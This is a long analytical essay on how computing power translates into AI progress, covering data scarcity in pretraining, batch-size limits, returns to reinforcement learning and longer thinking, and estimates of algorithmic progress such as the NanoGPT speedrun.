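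People do not write that much more each year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will be as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers keep training small models on extra text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* gives this range as an 80% interval. Its estimates of the stock leave out differences in quality, and good text is scarcer than text in general. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), good text is often scarce enough that developers train on the same data several times, a case the Chinchilla law doesn't cover.

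Repetition helps for a while. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights on the same text up to 64 times, or on paraphrases that a small language model had written. They then worked out how much new text each repeated or paraphrased token was worth:

effective text = D + η · D′

Here D is the new text, D′ is the repeated or paraphrased text, and η is a number normally between 0 and 1. The value of the extra tokens levelled off, and did so sooner for larger models. At 20 tokens per weight, the fitted constants imply that endless repetition is worth as much to a model with 600 million weights as adding new text about four times the length of the original. For the 289-billion-weight model in the example, it would be worth only about a third of the original length. That model is nearly 500 times larger than the largest one trained in the study, so I would trust the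 direction of the second estimate but not its size.

Other experiments with synthetic text look more promising. Qin and colleagues cite one in which rewriting web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and another in which a mix with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. The results don't necessarily conflict. A model can reach a given loss sooner on cleaner text and still hit a limit on how low its loss can go, since a paraphrase adds few new facts. The paraphrases in Qin and colleagues' study also came from a model with only 1.7 billion weights, and a better model might have produced more useful ones.

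Better text can also reduce the amount of text needed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that the best number of tokens per weight is lower for higher-quality data.

The evidence suggests that a shortage of good text already limits some pretraining runs, but it doesn't suggest that the leading developers have run out. Few of them publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't check. Genewein and colleagues think developers might overcome a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world. That would move much of the compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

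### Finishing the same run sooner

A developer can also use better hardware to train the same model faster. A year's progress in the speed of single chips would cut a 90-day run to about 67 days. Adding more chips works less well, because some of the work has to happen in order.

Training is a series of updates to the model's weights. For each update, the chips divide a *batch* of text, each chip computes how the weights should change based on its share, and the chips combine their results into one change. Each update must finish before the next can begin. Extra chips can therefore either process a batch faster, up to the point where they spend most of their time exchanging results, or process a larger batch.

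A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of the best direction for the weights, so the run needs fewer updates. This benefit fades beyond a size that Kaplan and colleagues call the critical batch size. A common approximation is

updates = S_min · (1 + B_crit / B)

compute = C_min · (1 + B / B_crit)

B is the batch size, B_crit the critical size, S_min the smallest possible number of updates and C_min the smallest possible amount of compute.

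| Batch size | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Compute, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

If the number of chips grows with the batch and each update takes the same amount of time, the first tenfold increase in chips makes the run 5.5 times as fast. The second makes it only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much compute.

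For the largest models Kaplan and colleagues trained, the critical batch size was about one to two million tokens near the end of the run, and it rises as the loss falls. Chinchilla's batches were 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later, so its training took between 600,000 and 700,000 updates. To finish in a week, the chips would have had to complete each update in less than a second.

Larger runs can use larger batches. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the number of updates in an efficient run grows only as C^0.03, where C is compute, so a run with ten times the compute would need just 7% more updates. But they assumed that the amount of text would grow slowly, and the Chinchilla results overturned that. If text grows as the square root of compute, then batch size, the number of updates, or both must grow faster than they expected. This may be one reason the longest training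 runs have kept getting longer even as developers have added chips.

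## What more computing power buys in reinforcement learning and in longer thinking

Pretraining depends on human-written text, and good text is getting scarce. Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on it much less, because the model produces most of its own training material by attempting problems. A developer with more compute can have the model try the same problems again and learn from the new attempts. But each attempt takes a lot of compute and yields very little information.

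### Learning from checked attempts

RL works best on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. (Learning from the reactions of live users is a separate matter, which a later section covers.) Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on some 50,000 maths problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt scored 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training software then compared each score with the average for that problem:

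advantage = score − average score of the 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software changes the weights to make every token in the right attempts more likely, including those in pointless detours, and every token in the wrong attempts less likely.

Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in all, with up to about 12,000 tokens of thinking per attempt. If all 16 attempts at a problem got the same score, every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from the compute used on them. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the update, and permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

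Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated how little a model can learn this way in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries

information per attempt = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model has a 50% chance of success, about 0.47 bits at 90% and about 0.08 bits at 99%, so a task becomes harder to learn from as the model becomes reliable at it. Ord assumes that an attempt at a hard maths problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, and guesses that a programming task of an hour or two takes about a million. In pretraining, each token of text carries about 3 bits of new information for most of the run, so 10,000 tokens would carry about 30,000 bits, compared with at most 1 bit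 for an attempt of the same length.

The real gap is probably smaller, because much of the surprise in ordinary text is noise. In the worked example for pretraining, the smallest model had a loss of 1.912, of which 1.817 was irreducible. The remaining 0.095 is about 0.14 bits per token, or 1,400 bits in 10,000 tokens, which is still far more than a single bit. Ord also notes that developers can sometimes award partial marks, and that knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, whereas the exact wording of a hasty online comment usually isn't. He suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so that RL can make a model extremely good at the tasks it trains on but brings fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere than pretraining did.

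### Two formulas for the gain

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time (GPU-hours) finding out how scores rise with RL compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they fitted a *log-sigmoid* law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

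The ceiling depended on the training method. In one test, the researchers switched the model's last layer to 32-bit numbers, which reduced small mismatches between the software that generated the attempts and the software that learned from them. This raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so no amount of compute would have reached 55% with the old setting. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised the ceiling, although they slowed early progress. Other changes mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The effects don't just add together. Once the researchers had combined all their best choices, going back to shorter numbers made little difference for the same model.

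Starting from a bigger model helped more. Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout did better than the 8-billion-weight model while using a sixth as much RL compute.

Most runs stop long before the ceiling. Over the middle of the S-curve, a straight line is a good approximation, and several groups now use this *log-linear* law:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Each tenfold rise in compute adds the same number of points, b, and R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref. The line rises without limit, so it must eventually predict impossible scores on any test with a maximum score.

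Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both laws to the same runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion weights and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on 48,000 maths problems. They also trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Training took 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at 512 problems, so each model made about 1.6 million attempts. The table uses their fitted values for the Qwen copy trained on both maths and code. The test is AIME 2024, 30 problems from a difficult American school competition. Qwen scored 14.3% on it before RL.

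| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score by the log-sigmoid law | Score by the log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,660 | 38% | 37% |
| 3,320 | 43% | 43% |
| 6,640 | 45% | 50% |

The two laws give almost the same results for the first three rows and then separate, because the log-sigmoid curve nears its ceiling of 47% while the straight line keeps adding 22 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. A short run therefore can't show which law will hold later. For one coding test, the fitted midpoint of the log-sigmoid curve was more than a million GPU-hours, which means little except that the curve hadn't started to bend.

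Extrapolation works over short distances. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. With Llama 4 Scout they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, almost a factor of three. In both cases they tested the model on unseen problems from the same collection it had trained on, which makes prediction easier. Cheng and colleagues used a harder test, extending the two Qwen runs to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute, and comparing the results with their predictions on other benchmarks. The predictions were reliable for maths, but much less so for coding and planning. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code flattened roughly as the log-sigmoid law predicted.

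Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model in which RL shifts probability from one problem-solving strategy to another. The model explains why both laws fit, but only over a limited range of compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found similar regularities outside language models, with the best model size and training settings for RL following power laws in compute.

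None of this work tests a compute increase of 100-fold or more. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, the compute used in a run doubles in only about five months.

### What carries over to other tasks

The same experiments give some support to Ord's suspicion about breadth. The table shows each model's percentage scores before and after Cheng and colleagues trained it on maths alone.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
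|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models got better at maths, but on other tasks, training on the same problems often helped one model and hurt the other. In one tool-use task, Qwen made the single correct call before the maths training. Afterwards, it made that call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so it failed the task. Such losses are a mild form of the forgetting that makes continual learning difficult.

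The choice of problems mattered as well as their number. Adding the 5,000 coding problems raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a maths test, from 33.1% to 46.2%.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked maths solutions by a larger Qwen model. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose to 63.0%, far above what RL achieved, but its coding score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths. This roughly fits the bit counts, since a model can learn something from every token of a worked solution but gets only one bit from a score at the end. The comparison isn't clean, because the learning rate for imitation was 50 times as high. Imitation also needs a teacher that can already solve the problems.

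Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new methods or makes it use its existing methods more often. One test is to let a model try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original Qwen solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. After maths training it solved 25, although its average score on a single attempt had doubled. The drop is weak evidence, because the original model had solved the two lost problems only three times and once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen rarely got right before training, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

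Cheng and colleagues sorted the solutions by method and found that the trained model used fewer methods per problem, an average of 2.7 compared with the original model's 3.2. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have found those methods with more tries.

### How pretraining affects the return

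A developer with more compute has to decide how to divide it between pretraining and RL. Testing many divisions on a large language model would be far too expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted

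R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute spent on RL. The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, and a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score almost perfectly (a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in size). The second term is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds, and this slope was steeper for models that had seen more text.

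Pretraining and RL complement each other, and a model that starts out weak gains little from a long RL run. The best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% across the budgets tested for one model with 20 million weights. In simulations with the fitted formula, the best share was about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million.

The largest of these models is far smaller than commercial models, and chess has fixed rules and exact answers. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text, and found the same pattern across 14 checkpoints. This makes it more plausible that the relationship holds for language, but the percentages probably shouldn't be applied to leading models.

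Among those models, the clearest public account comes from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Meta reports that the share of problems its model solves rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and that accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also grew. Meta takes this as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing its range of approaches. In the chess study, this last measure barely changed for the larger models. The two results are hard to compare because Meta used its training problems for the measurement and did not publish the amount of compute or a detailed method.

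### Longer thinking

Developers can also use compute to let a model think longer while it is in use, and each extra token takes about the same amount of compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) compares the return on this with the return on RL.

For inference, he found that scores on many reasoning tests rise from about 20% to about 80% when a model uses 100 times as many tokens, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. The slopes were similar on two versions of AIME and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, though some models level off earlier or gain more slowly.

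RL and longer thinking are closely linked. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which it was probably derived. At the same answer length, the newer model scored only slightly higher. Most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times as long. The developer pays for RL once, but the longer answers cost money every time someone uses the model.

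To measure the return on RL itself, Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Both show AIME scores over a hundredfold range of compute. The inference chart runs from roughly 20% to 80%, while the RL chart runs from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases to cover the same distance:

longer thinking: 60 points ÷ 30 points per tenfold = 2 tenfolds = 100×

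more RL: 60 points ÷ 15 points per tenfold = 4 tenfolds = 10,000×

In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and its successor o3, scores rise from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold.

If compute grew only through better chips, by 1.49-fold a year, a developer would need ln 10,000 / ln 1.49 ≈ 23 years to get 10,000 times as much RL compute for the same money. At the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, it would take just under 6 years, or about 7 if growth slows to 3.6-fold once runs reach their maximum length. A gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute works out to about 10 points a year at the fivefold pace and less than 3 a year from better chips alone.

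OpenAI covered much of that distance far more quickly because its RL compute had started from almost nothing. When RL uses only 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can multiply it by ten and add little to the total cost. The table shows how that changes as RL compute grows.

| RL compute as a multiple of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Rise in the total for the latest tenfold step |
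|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Each row adds about 15 points, but the last step uses about eight times as much compute as all the training before it. Khatri and colleagues estimated that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from China, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were close. He concluded that one or two more jumps were possible with little additional compute, and that developers would then have to rely mainly on longer thinking.

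### How far the argument holds

The figure of 10,000 depends on a few points on charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the axes of the original charts have no numbers and that outsiders can't see the details that affect such slopes. Ord can partly answer this because OpenAI later published a version with the relative amounts of compute marked. Even so, his readings of the two RL charts imply a figure between about 4,000 and 11,000, depending on the chart and on whether he fits a straight line or an S-curve. He also compares o3 with GPT-5 and finds the gap he would expect if GPT-5 had used ten times as much RL compute. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison can't confirm the rule.

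All the RL evidence in the essay comes from one company, but fits by Cheng and colleagues provide an outside check. Their log-linear slopes work out to between 3 points per tenfold increase in compute on a coding test and 22 on AIME 2024. The slopes on the two AIME tests range from 9 to 22, so Ord's 15 points looks typical for competition maths. It may be too optimistic for coding, although Cheng and colleagues used much smaller models and runs than OpenAI's.

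The slope also depends on the method. Epoch AI notes that the improved recipe from Khatri and colleagues rose more than twice as steeply as a widely used older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. If better methods and problems doubled the slope for large models too, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the RL compute rather than 10,000 times. That would take about 3 years at the fivefold pace, or about 12 from better chips alone. The weakest point in Ord's argument is that he treats the slope of the first two reasoning models as a lasting property of RL.

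His point about the cost of longer thinking applies more at a model's release than a year later. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, through cheaper chips, smaller models that imitate larger ones, and more concise reasoning. On the maths benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. If costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a hundred times as much thinking would cost the same as the original amount after two to three years. This would take about 12 years if only chips improved. The trend may overstate how good the cheaper models are, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

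RL can also shorten thinking. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. Other recent gains still come from using more computing power at inference. Muse Spark's best reported score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, was 58%, with several agents working in parallel.

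Leading models have continued to improve through 2026, which is consistent with Ord's forecast. Replying to readers after publication, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected RL compute to grow about tenfold more before it matched pretraining, and perhaps another tenfold after that, since OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could pay for a run of that size. By his rule, these two increases would together add about 30 points to a score in the middle of a benchmark's range. He also warned that scores on benchmarks that ignore cost might keep rising because developers spend more on each task, so scores at a fixed cost per task would be a better test of his forecast.

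## Whether better algorithms arrive independently of computing power

Better algorithms can raise performance without extra compute, as the improved RL recipe from Khatri and colleagues did. But a good part of the measured progress in algorithms seems to depend on compute, because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs and researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. If researchers found better algorithms at a steady rate regardless of chip progress, hardware would matter less for AI progress than the last two sections suggest.

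### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

Researchers rate a better algorithm by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss with the old method and 2 × 10²³ FLOP with the new one, a gain of 5. A developer that still uses 10²⁴ FLOP gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 5 × 10²⁴, provided the gain is the same at both scales. "Algorithm" here loosely means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the design of the network, the rule for changing the weights and often the choice of text.

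*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, is the usual starting point. It estimates from published results for hundreds of models that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives only a 32-fold increase in ten years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about twice that rate. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then fitted

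capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Models of one generation share their data and methods, so k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This yearly multiplier depends heavily on k. It is four to five using k from the two older Llama generations, and twenty using k from Llama 3.1, where extra compute helped less. With the error ranges included, it could be anywhere from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

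Both studies infer algorithmic progress from models that developers happened to release. Compute and algorithms improved together nearly every year, so a statistical fit can separate their effects only by making assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms on any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Simpler methods, which track the compute used by models at one level of capability, can give implausibly high growth rates. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the compute and performed about as well. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a gain of 5¹², or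 about 244 million times.

Ho still thinks that progress is fast, because several methods all give a gain of at least a few-fold a year. His best guess, counting post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. But he points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model would be about a million times as efficient. It's hard to see how the differences in their designs could explain a gain that large.

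### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the missing factor by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. In each ablation, they replaced one part of the model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

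Each change on its own gave less than a factor of 2. Rescaling the numbers inside the network at a better point in each layer gave 1.87, a newer rule for updating the weights 1.67, a better way to represent word order 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, including the switch to the Transformer, they should have made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as its pre-2017 predecessor. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both, the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient. One plausible reason is that parts of a modern design suit each other, so putting a single old part into a new model does more damage than that part did in the old one. Adding up progress from a list of inventions will usually give too high a total.

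Three improvements were hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took rough values from other studies: 2 for a design that uses only some of its weights for each token (mixture of experts), 3 for better text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is about 290 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000.

Their explanation is that the most important gains grow with compute. Before the Transformer, most language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read one token at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of the text so far. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs in many sizes and fitted a power law to the results:

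loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

C is training compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss, and α came out at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, so

gain of the Transformer over the LSTM ∝ C^0.39

By this formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The measured gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The fitted gain for the training runs of 2017 is about 77.

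The second change of this kind is the correction from Kaplan's advice on model size to the Chinchilla ratio, since the old advice wasted more compute the larger the run. At the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction is

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a log scale, the first two factors make up 88% of the total. The remaining shortfall against 22,000 is about 6.5-fold, which could come from better text, other inventions or errors in the fit.

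Some of what observers recorded as steady progress in algorithms was therefore growth in compute. A developer that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and never changed its design would still have seen its advantage over the LSTM increase, because its training runs kept getting larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of Transformers of the same design, trained on ever more compute, would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Developers with small compute budgets gained much less, and the researchers estimate the whole gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP at about 20-fold, less than a decade of growth under Moore's law.

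Better chips account for only part of that growth in compute, and most of it came from higher spending. If compute had grown only as fast as price-performance, 1.49-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage would have grown by about 17% a year with the same exponents.

This reconstruction rests on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and the runs of 2023 used at least 10,000 times as much compute. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, so these models could barely write. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could range from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction would still account for most of it, so their share is less uncertain than the total. The researchers also say they may have underestimated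 the LSTM, since few people have tried to tune one at large scale. I think the experiments show that the gain grows with compute over the range they cover, but not how long it keeps growing at that rate.

### How much comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better training data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data accounts for most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered or model-generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

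*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and a co-author, Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) describes a direct test. The researchers took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text improved results on ten fairly easy tests as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, better text and recipes were worth about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times per year, rather than the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall.

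Gains from better training data depend partly on the compute used to train other models, even though filtering text takes little computing power. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. A developer can't distil a model that nobody has trained, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities more than it produces new ones.

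The finding that data matters more than recipes may not hold for the largest models. Patel and his co-author note that careful filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to spare. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible. Many of the larger runs would have failed without changes that kept training stable and saved memory, and tests on small models don't measure that benefit.

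### Progress on a fixed machine

The clearest example of algorithms improving without better hardware is the *NanoGPT speedrun*, a contest in which the hardware is fixed. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible, and they may change almost anything else. The target is the loss Karpathy reached in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights.

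Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, keeps the list of records. The table shows some of them, with a later one that Wang (2026) reported.

| Date | Previous record | New record | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | Better step size, newer way to represent word order |
| October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | Muon, a new rule for updating the weights |
| October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | Several changes to the network's design |
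| November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | Attention to a much longer stretch of text, using a new software library |
| January 2025 | 3.14 min | 2.99 min | Five small changes, credited to six contributors |
| June 2026 | 79.7 s | 77.3 s | Work by an automated AI research system |

The record in June 2026 was about 35 times as fast as the first one, on the same type and number of chips. Some of the gain came from software that used the chips more fully, but most came from needing less text to reach the target. By early 2025, the best program needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's. That is a 14-fold rise in sample efficiency, which faster chips do not improve. A similar contest for models that work with tables of data, *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, cut the training time on one chip from 74 minutes to 55 seconds.

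According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, 77 records cut the time 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. That rate needs some care because the starting point was close to a 2019 design, and the early entrants were catching up on five years of research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of the Gundlach team, spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year with the text and model size held constant. That is slightly faster than chips improved in price-performance, and nearly equal to the rate the Gundlach experiments imply for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

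METR also sorted the records by where each idea came from, with an AI model's help. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up learning 6.7-fold, ideas they adapted 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented for the contest 1.6-fold. The machine stayed fixed, but most of the ideas came from outside, including from developers with far more compute. For example, two of the techniques follow Google's Gemma 2 model. The contest shows that better algorithms can raise learning speed on old hardware, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers could have found those algorithms without large machines.

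The optimizer Muon is the best counterexample to the claim that finding better algorithms takes large amounts of computing power. Its inventors developed it in small training contests, first with images and then with NanoGPT, where it made training about 1.5 times as sample-efficient. Developers have since used it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Other gains shrink as models grow. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 NanoGPT program to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5-fold gain, whereas the same program was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline on the small model. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at large scale.

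Outside the contest, falling training costs reflect improvements in both hardware and software. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), can now train a model better than the largest GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that a dollar bought about 11 times as much chip speed in 2024 as in 2019. If so, better chips cut the cost roughly 11-fold, and better programs and training text cut it about another 55-fold, for a total fall of about 600-fold.

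MLPerf Training, the computer industry's main contest for training speed, mixes them even more. It sets a model and a target quality, as the speedrun does, but entrants choose the type and number of chips. A faster time can therefore come from a new chip, better software or a bigger machine. Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* reports that when Microsoft's cloud business enlarged its machine from 7,168 chips to 8,192, each update of the weights still took 1.27 seconds. The machine processed about 14% more text in the same time, but the model learned no more from each token. MLPerf results are useful for judging how fast a company can train a given model, but they are a poor guide to progress in algorithms.

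### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms, because small tests can overrate or underrate how well an idea will work at the scale where developers will use it. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In the Gundlach experiments, by contrast, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was several times larger in the largest runs than in the smallest, so a laboratory limited to the smallest runs would have underrated it. An algorithm might even do worse than its rival in small runs and better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such algorithms harder to find as well as less useful.

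Searching for a better algorithm can take a lot of computing even when the models are tiny. In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect set two AI coding agents to work on a branch of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps and lets entrants change little besides the rule for updating the weights. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of chip time, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. The company was using idle chips, so the agents had little reason to save compute, and a careful human might have needed far fewer runs.

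Whether labour can replace compute in this work matters because AI systems may soon supply a great deal of labour. Some researchers expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors faster and faster on the same chips. The usual models of this process depend on a number r, the returns to research. Each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows.

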